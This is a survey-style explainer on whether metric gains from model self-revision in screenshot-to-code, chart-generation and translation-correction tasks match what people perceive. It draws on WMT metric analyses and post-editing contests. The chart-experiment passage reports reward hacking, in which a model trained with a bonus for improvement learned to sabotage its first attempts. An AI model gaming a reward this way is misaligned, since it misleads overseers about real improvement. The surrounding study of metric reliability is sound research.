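
### Design2Code

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, collected 484 real web pages and tested three ways of prompting a model to reproduce them. In *direct prompting*, the model gets only a screenshot of the page. *Text-augmented prompting* adds all the page's text, so the model doesn't have to read it from the screenshot. In *self-revision*, the model gets the code it wrote with text-augmented prompting, a picture of the page that code produces, the original screenshot and the page's text, and then revises the code.

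Five metrics compare the rendered page with the target. For the first four, a program finds the blocks of text on each page and pairs those with similar wording.

- Block match is the area of the paired blocks on both pages divided by the area of all blocks on both pages. A page that reproduces 80% of the target's text area and adds nothing else scores (80 + 80)/(100 + 80), or 0.89.
- Text measures the share of characters that paired blocks have in common.
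- Position is 1 minus the distance between the centres of paired blocks, horizontal or vertical, whichever is larger. Distances are fractions of the page's width or height.
- Colour compares the text colours of paired blocks, using a formula that approximates how different they look to people.
- CLIP similarity compares the pages as whole images, with the text masked. CLIP is a neural network that represents an image's content as a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists.

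For 100 of the pages, Si and colleagues also had five people compare each result with a page Gemini 1.0 Pro produced by direct prompting and say which was closer to the target. A win or a loss required at least three of them to agree, and anything else was a tie. The table combines wins and ties, as the published counts do.

| Model | Prompt | Block | Text | Position | Colour | CLIP | Won or tied | Lost |
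|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Direct | 85.8 | 97.4 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 74 | 26 |
| | Text-augmented | 87.6 | 98.2 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 87.2 | 82 | 18 |
| | Self-revision | 88.8 | 98.1 | 81.1 | 72.9 | 87.2 | 85 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 93.0 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 | 96 | 4 |
| | Text-augmented | 92.4 | 98.6 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 89.9 | 96 | 4 |
| | Self-revision | 92.7 | 98.6 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 97 | 3 |
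| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Direct | 80.2 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 84.4 | Baseline | Baseline |
| | Text-augmented | 84.8 | 96.9 | 70.4 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 61 | 39 |
| | Self-revision | 84.1 | 96.6 | 70.1 | 66.2 | 84.3 | 60 | 40 |

People ranked GPT-4V's revised pages above its text-augmented ones, while the metrics were mixed. Block match and position rose by about a point each, text and colour fell by 0.1, and CLIP similarity didn't change. But the human counts differ by only three pages. Even if those were the only pages whose result changed, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The human count rose more, from 74 to 82, when the model was given the text.

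Nobody compared a revised page with its own first version. Both versions might beat Gemini's page even if one is clearly better than the other, so the test doesn't measure the discernible share or the net improvement.

### Which scores predicted people's choices

Si and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used the differences in the five scores to predict which of two pages people preferred. It was right on 79.9% of the comparisons it had not been fitted to. Position and block match had the largest weights (0.76 and 0.74), followed by CLIP similarity (0.49) and colour (0.35).

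The weight for text was negative, at −0.35. Si and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to layout, colour and missing content than to detailed wording. The negative weight probably doesn't mean that people dislike accurate wording, since the text score covers only matched blocks and missing text already lowers the block match score.

A similar model estimated how often each system would beat the baseline across all 484 pages. Its estimates correlated with the human results at 0.975 across ten systems, but they tracked changes within one system less well. For GPT-4V, the estimates were 81.0% with direct prompting, 81.4% with the text added and 85.7% after revision, so nearly all the predicted gain came from revision, whereas most of the gain in the human results came from adding the text. The human percentages have standard errors of about 4 points, so this mismatch may be due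 to chance.

A page can also improve by departing from its target. When people saw GPT-4V's revised pages next to the originals, without being told which was which, they judged the model's page better designed in 64% of cases. Every metric in the table would count those departures as errors.

### A gain that revision did not produce

The three prompts are easy to confuse when later work reuses the scores. *VisRefiner* (Deng, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares models before and after one revision and takes its figures for commercial models from Design2Code. It uses the result of the direct prompt as the first attempt, although the revision started from the page produced by the text-augmented prompt. Its table gives the average of the five metrics on a set of 80 harder pages.

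| Model | Direct | Text-augmented | Revised | Gain over direct | Gain over actual first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 | +5.2 | +2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9 | 86.0 | 84.6 | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75.6 | 80.9 | 80.3 | +4.7 | −0.6 |

Revising lowered both Claude models' average scores. They appeared to benefit from revision because they had gained from receiving the page's text. GPT-4o gained from revising, but by less than half the reported amount.

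### Counting visible improvements

Deng and colleagues also ran the human comparison missing from Design2Code. Annotators compared each model's revised page with its first version and recorded an improvement, a degradation or a tie, meaning no visible change. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, nearly half of the revisions were ties. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B had fewer ties and more improvements. VisRefiner, a version of the small model trained to correct differences between a page and its target, had the fewest ties but slightly more degradations.

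The average scores don't show this pattern. On the harder pages, revision raised the small model's average by 1.1 points and VisRefiner's by only 0.7, even though VisRefiner's revisions were more often visible.

The main metric in the chart experiment records what the code draws and scores from 0 to 100 how closely the chart type, layout, text and colours match the target's. Code that crashes produces no chart to score, so Tang and colleagues separated gains on charts that rendered both before and after revision from gains due to code that ran only after revision.

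| Model | Code ran, first → second | Overall score gain | Gain where both ran | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5% → 74.3% | +1.0 | −0.36 | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5% → 93.2% | +3.6 | +0.22 | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8% → 85.5% | +1.5 | −1.03 | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.2% → 95.5% | +0.4 | −0.26 | 13.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 96.7% | +1.1 | +0.85 | 22.4% | 12.0% |
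| MM-ReCoder | 92.5% → 96.5% | +1.3 | +0.30 | 7.3% | 4.5% |

All six models gained overall, but three made their working charts slightly worse on average. Replacing an error message with a chart is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that a model can see what is wrong with a picture. MM-ReCoder, which Tang and colleagues trained to revise, changed few scores but raised more than it lowered.

The 76.5% figure applies only to charts whose scores rose. If it holds for MM-ReCoder's charts that rendered both times, revision visibly improved 76.5% of the 7.3% that scored higher, or about one chart in 18. The model's developers did the checking, and they knew that the scores had risen. They also examined charts whose scores had fallen, but only to sort the failures by cause. Of MM-ReCoder's 26 failures, for example, they classed 13 as coding errors and 8 as diagnosis errors. These categories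 don't show how many charts looked worse, so they don't give the net improvement.

The figure might also include charts that failed to run at first, which would be certain to look better once they ran. Out of every 100 test charts, at least 4 went from crashing to running, and about 7 ran both times and scored higher. If all 4 counted as visible improvements, only about 60% of the other 7 would have visibly improved.

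Tang and colleagues selected examples of successful revision for training by requiring the score to rise by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that this gain was enough for a visible improvement. It is a useful rule of thumb, but they don't report how often people could see a difference of that size.

### A visible improvement from a worse start

Another of their experiments shows that even a large, obvious improvement can be worthless. During training, they gave the model a bonus whenever its second chart scored higher than its first, and the model learned to earn the bonus by making its first charts worse.

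| Training | First score | Second score | Charts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| With the bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |

A blind comparison of the two attempts would probably have confirmed most of these improvements, but the final charts were hardly better than those from the model trained without the bonus. Detecting the problem requires comparing the second attempts with another model's output, or the first attempts with what the model could do before.

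### What image similarity misses

Design2Code's version of CLIP shrinks each screenshot to 224 by 224 pixels. On a page 1,280 pixels wide, a 24-pixel icon becomes about 4 pixels wide, so CLIP is unlikely to detect any distortion in it. The other scores average over text blocks, which dilutes local errors. If one block out of 20 is off by a tenth of the page, the position score falls only from 1 to 0.995.

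People can react strongly to such errors. In *DOne*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that detects a page's regions and small elements before writing the code. They showed 20 developers and designers unlabelled results from four systems for 50 web pages, in random order, and asked which was closest to the original. The table also gives CLIP similarity and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each system to S2C, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model.

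| System | CLIP similarity | GPT-4o's preference over S2C | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOne | 0.744 | 72.3% | 58.6% |
| DCGen | 0.673 | 66.2% | 2.6% |
| CoT2C | 0.650 | 62.5% | 23.3% |
| S2C | 0.648 | Baseline | 15.5% |

DCGen came second on both automatic measures but received almost no votes. Participants complained of distorted icons and misaligned elements. The vote exaggerates DCGen's weakness, because a system that came second on every page would receive no votes. But the comments fit what is known about CLIP, and the GPT-4o judge evidently missed the defects too.

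This study compares systems rather than revisions, but the weakness matters for revision because many revisions fix small details. Element-based scores have similar weaknesses. For example, Tang and colleagues show a chart with overlapping labels that got a perfect score on their rule-based metric.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *UI2Code^N* that CLIP also understates large differences. GPT-5 scored 81.6 on CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.8, although an LLM judge accepted 89.7% of GPT-5's pages and only 41.9% of Qwen's. When they trained a model with CLIP similarity as the reward, its pages got worse according to the judge.

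### Testing whether a page got better

Yang and colleagues also built a direct test of revision, which they call *polishing*. It contains 100 synthetic and 100 real web pages, each with an imperfect first version. The evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the target, the first rendering and the polished one. It scores both renderings from 0 to 100 and picks the one closer to the target. A model's result is the share of pages on which the polished version wins.

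| Model | Real pages | Synthetic pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 68% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 66% |
| UI2Code^N | 80% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 23% | 38% |

The remaining pages include any that got worse as well as any that stayed the same, so GPT-4o's 26% could describe a model that rarely changes anything visible or one that often makes pages worse.

In a pilot study to validate the evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 94% of the time on whether polishing had improved a page, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 77% for o4-mini. Yet o4-mini had agreed with people on 92% of 100 pages when it only had to judge how well a single page matched its target.

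As with GPT-4's verdicts on Self-Refine, agreement may be high partly because most revisions in the sample had helped. UI2Code^N may also have an advantage, because the judge that rewarded it was trained on preferences from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Polishing raised the scores of 74.5% of the pages that had started below 80 points, but only 53.1% of those that had started at 80 or above. Some of this gap is probably due to regression to the mean. Yang and colleagues attribute many of the score changes among good pages to stylistic differences that do not matter in practice.

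Other checks suggest that people agree with a visual metric more often when the score difference is large. In *AesCode* (2026), a visual score matched people's choices between two designs in 80.66% of comparisons, and more often when the scores were further apart. For *1D-Bench* (2026), 20 annotators ranked 50 pairs of renderings, and their preferences correlated with the difference in similarity scores. Neither check compared first and second attempts.

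A screenshot also can't show whether the underlying code is good. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) lists structure and ease of maintenance as qualities that visual metrics miss, and people who see only screenshots miss them too. Yang and colleagues checked for one possible shortcut, fixing elements at exact coordinates instead of building a flexible layout. Only 0.5% of elements in their model's pages had fixed positions, down from 0.7% before the final stage of training.

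### More rounds of revision

Newer models don't necessarily benefit from more attempts. In *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revised real web pages for 15 rounds. GPT-5.2's average score peaked at 0.94 points above its starting score and finished 0.34 points above it. GPT-5.4's average score was up 2.15 points by the second round but finished 0.20 points below where it started.

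A change to a single line of code can move or resize elements elsewhere on the page. In one example, a model tried to attach a grey bar to the correct part of the page, but the new version had the wrong page scale, bar length and background colour. Finding an error may be as hard as fixing it. In *Vision2Code* (2026), three revisions raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score from 1.60 to 1.63 and lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's from 3.85 to 3.81. The paper suggests that the models struggled to identify what was wrong with their own renderings.

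Outside feedback can help. In *Sketch2Code* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2024), models built web pages from rough sketches and revised them using feedback from a simulated user who could see the finished design. Over five rounds, visual similarity improved by up to 7.1% for the best commercial models. Human ratings agreed well with a separate layout metric, but people rated only the first attempts.

The apparent benefit of extra revisions also depends on which version is scored. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's current page fell from 87.5 to 86.6 over five revisions, but rose to 87.9 when they counted the best version so far. For VisRefiner, the current page's average rose from 92.0 to 92.6, and the best version so far reached 94.2. Keeping the best version is realistic here because the user already has the target picture to compare it with. But part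 of the gain comes from choosing versions whose scores happened to be too high, and the human comparison covered only one revision.

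## How large a metric difference readers of translations notice

The chart experiment did not establish how often people can see a score gain of a given size. Machine translation has much better data, because researchers have collected human ratings and automatic scores for thousands of systems. Two large analyses compare these ratings and scores. The first measures how often people prefer the system with the higher metric score, and the second estimates how large a metric difference has to be before human ratings are likely to show a statistically significant difference.

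### How often people agree with the metric

Kocmi and colleagues used a private dataset of 6,530 pairs of translation systems, covering 94 languages. People had rated both systems in each pair. A metric matched the human ratings on a pair if it gave the higher score to the system people had rated higher.

Agreement over the whole dataset would mix large score differences with tiny ones. Kocmi and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by the size of the metric difference. For each size, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and calculated the share on which the metric agreed with people. The estimate for a difference of 1 BLEU point, for example, comes from pairs that were between about 0.9 and 1.1 points apart. They then fitted a smooth curve to these noisy shares:

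agreement = *c* / (1 + e^(−*kd*))

Here *d* is the metric difference, *c* is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and *k* sets how quickly agreement approaches *c* as *d* grows. The published thresholds for BLEU imply a *c* of about 0.88 and a *k* of about 1, so a difference of 2.34 points gives 0.88/(1 + e^(−2.34)), or 80% agreement.

The table gives the difference needed for each level of agreement. The metric chrF resembles BLEU but counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. COMET22 uses a reference translation, while COMETKiwi22 does not. Scores from both normally lie between 0 and 1.

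| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET22 | 0.0018 | 0.0035 | 0.0056 | 0.0094 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.0016 | 0.0033 | 0.0053 | 0.0085 |

Translation researchers have often treated a gain of half a BLEU point as an improvement. On this curve, people agree that a translation with such a gain is better only about 55% of the time.

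The thresholds are approximate. Before smoothing, BLEU needed a difference of about 3.5 points to reach 80% agreement, not 2.34. The smoothed curve also starts at half its maximum, so it gives BLEU 44% agreement when the two scores are equal, which is worse than guessing and can't be right. The averages also don't hold for every pair of systems. In one pair from 2023, all ten metrics gave the higher score to the system that people rated lower. COMET22 did so by 0.006, which is enough for 80% agreement according to the table.

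On 1,414 public system pairs from 2022 and 2023, larger metric differences again went with higher agreement with people. COMET22 agreed more often than its thresholds predicted, and an older COMET version much less often. Almost none of the systems in the private dataset were large language models, so the thresholds may not suit current translation systems. COMETKiwi22's agreement had already fallen in the newer data, from 84.3% on pairs rated between 2019 and 2021 to 74.5% on those from 2022 and 2023, perhaps because the newer systems were closer in quality.

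### When human ratings differ significantly

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives cutoffs for over 40 metrics and LLM judges, calculated from the 2025 results. The translation competition included around 20 systems for each language pair, and the organisers chose hard-to-translate source texts. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and rated it from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). The cutoffs combine data from the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

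The calculation has three steps.

1. For each pair of systems, a one-sided paired t-test compares the human scores for the same passages. It weighs the average difference against how much the difference varies from passage to passage. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.
2. *Isotonic regression* estimates how the probability of a significant human difference depends on the metric difference. It finds the curve that fits the data best without ever going down.
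3. The cutoff is the metric difference at which this curve reaches 80%.

Suppose someone sorts the system pairs by metric difference, from smallest to largest, into four equal groups, and people's ratings differ significantly in 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% of them. A bigger metric lead shouldn't make a human difference less likely, so the drop from 50% to 40% is probably noise. The second step, isotonic regression, averages the two middle groups, giving 20%, 45%, 45% and 90%. Unlike the curve fitting that Kocmi and colleagues used, it assumes no particular shape.

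The 2025 analysis also considered the direction of the difference. A metric that scored one system higher counted as wrong only when people significantly preferred the other.

Lavie and colleagues then repeated the calculation without the human ratings, testing whether the metric's own difference was significant. They used *bootstrap resampling*, which forms many alternative test sets by drawing passages at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and checks how consistently the same system scores higher.

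| Metric | Cutoff for a significant human difference | Cutoff for a significant metric difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 | 4.2 |
| COMET22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 | 4.1 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.048 | 0.0046 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

Both cutoffs are set where significance is 80% likely. Lavie and colleagues tested the human cutoffs on system pairs they had left out of the fitting. For the metrics in the table, between 82% and 100% of the differences predicted to be significant were.

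### Significant gains that people may not confirm

A gain of 1.5 BLEU points falls between the two cutoffs. It is probably too large to result from the choice of test passages, but a human evaluation on the scale of WMT's might well find no significant difference. The same is true of a COMET22 gain of 0.01. The range between the cutoffs is especially wide for COMETKiwi22, where a gain can be ten times the size needed for significance on the metric and still be below the human cutoff.

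The two cutoffs differ partly because significance depends on the size of the test set. Kocmi and colleagues sampled test sets of different sizes for the same pairs of systems. As the test sets grew, the average metric difference stayed roughly constant, but the p-value kept falling. If a metric averages over passages, its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of passages, so four times as many passages halve the smallest significant difference. With enough text, a metric can show a significant gain that no reader would care about.

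The human cutoff has the same weakness, because it also rests on a significance test. If WMT had collected more ratings, smaller differences in human ratings would have become significant, and the cutoffs would probably have been lower. A difference of 3.0 BLEU points is therefore neither the smallest that people can notice nor a minimal important difference like those used for health questionnaires.

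A statistically significant difference in human ratings may also be invisible in any one translation. Suppose people rate 400 passages from two systems, and the second system leads by an average of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 20 for the differences between paired ratings. The standard error is 20/√400, or 1 point, so the lead is significant (p = 0.02). But if the differences follow a normal distribution, the second system has the higher rating in only 54% of passages and the lower rating in 46%, a net improvement of 8%. Someone who compared a handful of translations would be unlikely to notice it.

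The two analyses also give different cutoffs. In the older data, the metric and human ratings agree on the better system 80% of the time at a difference of 2.34 BLEU points, 0.0056 on COMET22 or 0.0053 on COMETKiwi22. In the 2025 data, the differences needed for an 80% chance that human ratings differ significantly are 1.3, 3 and 9 times as large, respectively. Some increase is expected because ratings can favour the same system as the metric without differing significantly, but this doesn't explain why the increase is so much larger for the two COMET metrics than for BLEU.

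### Systems tuned to the metric

Kocmi and colleagues recommended COMETKiwi22 as the main metric for translation. Its rankings matched human judgments on 81.5% of all system pairs in their study, compared with 70.3% for BLEU. BLEU did better in the 2025 competition, where Lavie and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0.5 is roughly chance and the best scores go to metrics that rank systems as people do, with similar confidence. BLEU scored 0.770 and COMETKiwi22 scored 0.526. A control metric that uses only the source text, and so can't distinguish between systems, scored 0.509.

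One possible reason is that developers now build systems around such metrics. Some use a metric's score as part of the reward during training. Others generate many candidate translations and use a metric to pick one, either the candidate with the highest score (*quality estimation re-ranking*) or the one it scores as most similar to the others (*minimum Bayes risk decoding*). *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic scores, warned that its ranking might favour systems that use either selection method.

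Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating agreement using only systems unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | Agreement, all systems | Agreement, systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-QE | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
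| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET22 and MetricX-25-QE, another neural metric, agreed with people more after the systems suspected of tuning were removed. Agreement hardly changed for BLEU and chrF, which few developers now optimise. Tuning would produce this pattern, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Removing systems also changed the mix of translations, and agreement fell by up to 0.09 for some of the smaller judges. Tuning explains little of COMETKiwi22's poor result, since its agreement was still close to chance after the removal. The unfamiliar languages and longer, harder passages may have contributed more.

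Another control, which uses only the translation as input, was among the metrics that improved most. It rose from 0.572 to 0.684, although developers have little reason to optimise such a limited metric. It was trained on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions and uses the same underlying language model as COMET22, so tuning a system to one metric may also inflate its scores on similar metrics. If so, a second version of COMET would be a weak check on a revision guided by COMET.

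Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The same caution applies to a revision loop that uses a metric to choose which version to keep. Its score on that metric could rise by more than the 2025 cutoff without the improvement that such a gain normally indicates.

### The 2026 competition

The next competition changed most of the conditions behind the 2025 cutoffs. WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs, about half of them new, and its reference translations were edited from machine output or generated synthetically rather than written from scratch by translators. Annotators rate several translations at once, following *Contrastive ESA* (2026).

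*Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces results from this competition for eight language pairs. The first column below measures agreement on which systems are better. The second shows the correlation between differences in metric scores and differences in human scores for translations that annotators saw on the same screen.

| Metric | Agreement on systems | Correlation of differences |
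|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The second column is more relevant to score gains after revision because it compares versions of the same passage, and the LLM judges perform clearly better on it. But the versions come from different systems rather than from a draft and its revision.

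These results measure agreement, so they can't replace the 2025 cutoffs. A newer judge also needs its own cutoff rather than GPT-4.1's, because cutoffs vary widely between models. In 2025, twelve models received the same scoring prompt, and their human cutoffs ranged from 0.37 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 6.1 for GPT-4.1.

### Applying the cutoffs to revisions

All these cutoffs apply to averages over whole test sets, and metrics are much less reliable on a single passage. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three neural metrics, including COMETKiwi, on individual passages from the 2025 competition. When two translations of a passage had different human scores, the metrics gave the better one a higher score only 56% to 58% of the time.

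Human ratings of single passages are unreliable too. In an experiment in *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators who had or were studying for degrees in English each scored 651 translations from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. On average, each annotator agreed with the experts' final ranking of two translations only 54.7% of the time, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. Ties may have lowered this figure, but one person's judgment of one pair still seems to be a poor test of any metric.

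The raters in these competitions also read differently from the public. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human* (2026) compared human and machine translations of literary passages. Where readers agreed, they usually preferred the human version, while the metrics scored the machine version higher. COMETKiwi's scores had a correlation of −0.32 with readers' preferences.

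People may notice an improvement even when the metric gain is below the cutoff. Some systems in the 2025 competition wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, and annotators gave many of these translations almost no points. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations with a human score below 10, using F1, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator had an F1 of 86%, but one judge built on OpenAI's o3 had only 23%, although it was among the best at ranking systems. Correcting the alphabet would be an obvious improvement to any Serbian reader but might barely change that judge's score.

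A draft and its revision also share most of their text, unlike translations from the systems behind the cutoffs. To save effort, the 2025 organisers collected human ratings only for the half of the source passages that the systems had translated most differently. A light revision, by contrast, differs little from its draft. This overlap could make a small gain in score more trustworthy, just as BLEU was more reliable for comparing successive versions of one system than for comparing unrelated systems.

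Unchanged translations also dilute the average. If a model changes one translation in five and improves those by 0.017 on COMET22, the average over the whole test set rises by only 0.0034, which is below even the cutoff for a significant metric difference. People who read only the changed translations might well notice the improvement. Averaging only the changed translations avoids this dilution, but the 2025 cutoffs have not been validated for that use. They come from competing systems, not from the same campaign's correction task, in which systems edited existing translations.

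## Corrected translations scored by COMET

*Automatic post-editing* is a form of revision in which a system gets a source text and an existing translation and corrects the translation's errors. WMT ran contests in this task from 2015. The organisers scored each entry against human corrections of the same translations, and in several rounds people also rated the results. The 2025 correction task used only automatic scores, and the winner had chosen its translations with the same COMET model that scored them.

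### The post-editing contests

The main metric was *translation edit rate* (TER), the number of edits needed to turn an output into the human correction, divided by the number of words in that correction. An edit can insert, delete or replace a word, or move a group of words. WMT expressed TER as a percentage, so a score of 20 means about one edit for every five words. Lower scores are better. The baseline returned every translation unchanged.

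How much an entry could gain depended heavily on the quality of the original translations. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) reports large gains on the output of a phrase-based system, an older type that assembles translations from short fragments. The best results beat the baseline by 6.24 TER points and 9.53 BLEU points. On the output of a neural system, the best gains were only 0.38 TER points and 0.8 BLEU points.

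The neural translations left less to fix. The next year's contest reused them, and Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* that about a quarter needed no correction, so any edit to those could only worsen the score. The winning entry changed 366 of 1,023 sentences. TER improved for 187 of them, got worse for 110 and stayed the same for 69. Overall, TER improved by 0.78 points. Human raters gave the winner's output an average of 88.9 out of 100, the unedited translations 87.4 and the human corrections 90.4. The winner beat four of the eight other versions in pairwise tests, but in the main significance test every entry fell in the same group as the unedited output.

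In 2020 the contest moved to Wikipedia articles and weaker neural systems, which left more room for improvement. Professional linguists saw the source sentence with one translation at a time and rated how well the translation conveyed its meaning. The table shows each team's main entry, as reported in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020).

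| Version | English–German TER | Human rating | English–Chinese TER | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Reference | 83.5 | Reference | 86.3 |
| Huawei | 20.52 | 82.2 | 47.36 | 77.2 |
| Alibaba | 27.03 | 76.2 | | |
| POSTECH-ETRI | 27.37 | 77.3 | 54.92 | 77.0 |
| Bering Lab | 27.61 | 74.3 | | |
| POSTECH | 28.41 | 75.8 | | |
| Unedited translation | 31.56 | 71.5 | 59.49 | 74.0 |
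| KAIST | 32.00 | 71.0 | | |

For German, TER and the raters rank the entries nearly the same way. With the human correction excluded, they agree on the order of 19 of the 21 pairs, and the two disagreements involve entries with similar scores. The gains over the unedited translation also match, at roughly one rating point per TER point. The correlation between these gains is 0.96, but it depends heavily on the best and worst of only six entries.

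In the Chinese results, by contrast, Huawei's entry was 7.56 TER points better than POSTECH-ETRI's, but its average rating was only 0.2 points higher. Huawei improved 673 of the 1,000 sentences and worsened 227, while POSTECH-ETRI improved 566 and worsened 265. These counts can mislead in the same way as the average TER, because a sentence counts as improved if its TER fell. Huawei's system also received a Google Translate version of each sentence, so part of its gain may have come from a second translation rather than from revising the first.

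TER was therefore a good guide to whether an entry beat the unedited translation, but less reliable on how much better it was. The raters scored each version separately, so the contests did not measure the discernible share.

### The 2025 correction task

In the 2025 version of the task, systems also received information about the quality of each translation. WMT (2025) supplied a score and the location and severity of each error, and asked for corrections with "as few changes as possible". The test set had 6,000 translations from English, 1,000 each into Chinese, Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian. Two formulas measured the results:

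COMET gain = COMET(source, corrected translation) − COMET(source, original translation)

gain-to-edit ratio = COMET gain / TER(original translation, corrected translation)

Systems were ranked by the first measure, the score gain on a reference-free metric. The second measure divides that gain by the share of words changed, so it favors systems that improve the score with fewer edits. If one system gains 0.010 by changing one word in 20, its ratio is 0.010/0.05, or 0.2. Another system that gains 0.020 by changing half the words has a ratio of only 0.04.

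Three teams submitted six entries, and the organisers added two baselines built on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The table gives Lavie and colleagues' reported averages over the six languages. BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a human reference, did not count towards the ranking.

| System | Approach | COMET gain | Gain-to-edit ratio | BLEURT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
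| SurreyPAI 1 | Translate afresh, keep the best-scoring version | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Phrase 1 | Improve fluency, with reasoning steps | 0.003 | 0.006 | −0.011 |
| Baseline 2 | Edit with the help of detected errors | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| Baseline 1 | Translate everything afresh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Pacifico | Explain the errors, then correct them | −0.006 | −0.033 | −0.024 |
| Phrase 3 | Correct errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.118 |
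| Phrase 2 | Improve fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 | −0.116 |
| SurreyPAI 2 | Replace the marked errors | −0.011 | −0.007 | −0.011 |

A system that returned every translation unchanged would have scored 0 and beaten four of the six entries. Most of the original translations came from large language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Lavie and colleagues compare this with earlier rounds, in which post-editing systems could improve phrase-based output but had trouble with neural output.

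The gain-to-edit ratios are hard to trust. Dividing the winner's gain by its ratio gives an edit rate of about 1.26, or more than one edit per word, yet the winner returned nearly half of the translations unchanged. Its developer reports a ratio of 0.00062. If the developer expressed TER as a percentage, this is equivalent to a ratio of 0.062 and an edit rate of 0.32, which is much more plausible. The ratio had no effect on who won.

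### A winner that translated afresh

*Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes both SurreyPAI systems. In the winning system, up to six small open models translated each English text from scratch, without seeing the original translation or its marked errors. COMETKiwi then scored the new translations and the original, and the system kept the highest-scoring one unedited. The COMET gain was 0.0201.

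The system kept the original translation in 2,829 cases and chose one by Tower+ 9B, a model trained for translation, in 2,836. The other five models supplied about 340 in total. In question-answering terms, this is re-solving followed by selection, because the new translations were not based on the first attempt.

Padmanabhan's other system was much closer to what the task asked for. It replaced marked errors with blanks and had Tower+ fill them in. It left translations with a quality score of 0.90 or more unchanged, and in those between 0.50 and 0.90 it replaced minor errors only if there were no more serious ones. This system lowered the COMET score by 0.0108. Some of the damage would be obvious to any reader, such as the English word "HEARTBREAK" left between underscores in the middle of a sentence in one Japanese translation.

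### Selecting and scoring with the same model

The term "COMET gain" does not specify which COMET model measured the gain. Lavie and colleagues identify the scoring model in a footnote as wmt22-cometkiwi-da, the full name of COMETKiwi22. Padmanabhan gives the same name for the model that chose the translations, so the same model both selected and scored them.

The original was always among the candidates, so the winner's score could not be lower than the original's for any translation. The average gain would have been positive even if none of the new translations were better. Suppose two versions of each text are equally good and the metric's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The higher score is then on average *σ*/√π, or 0.56*σ*, above the true value. A standard deviation of 0.036 would be enough to produce the whole gain of 0.0201.

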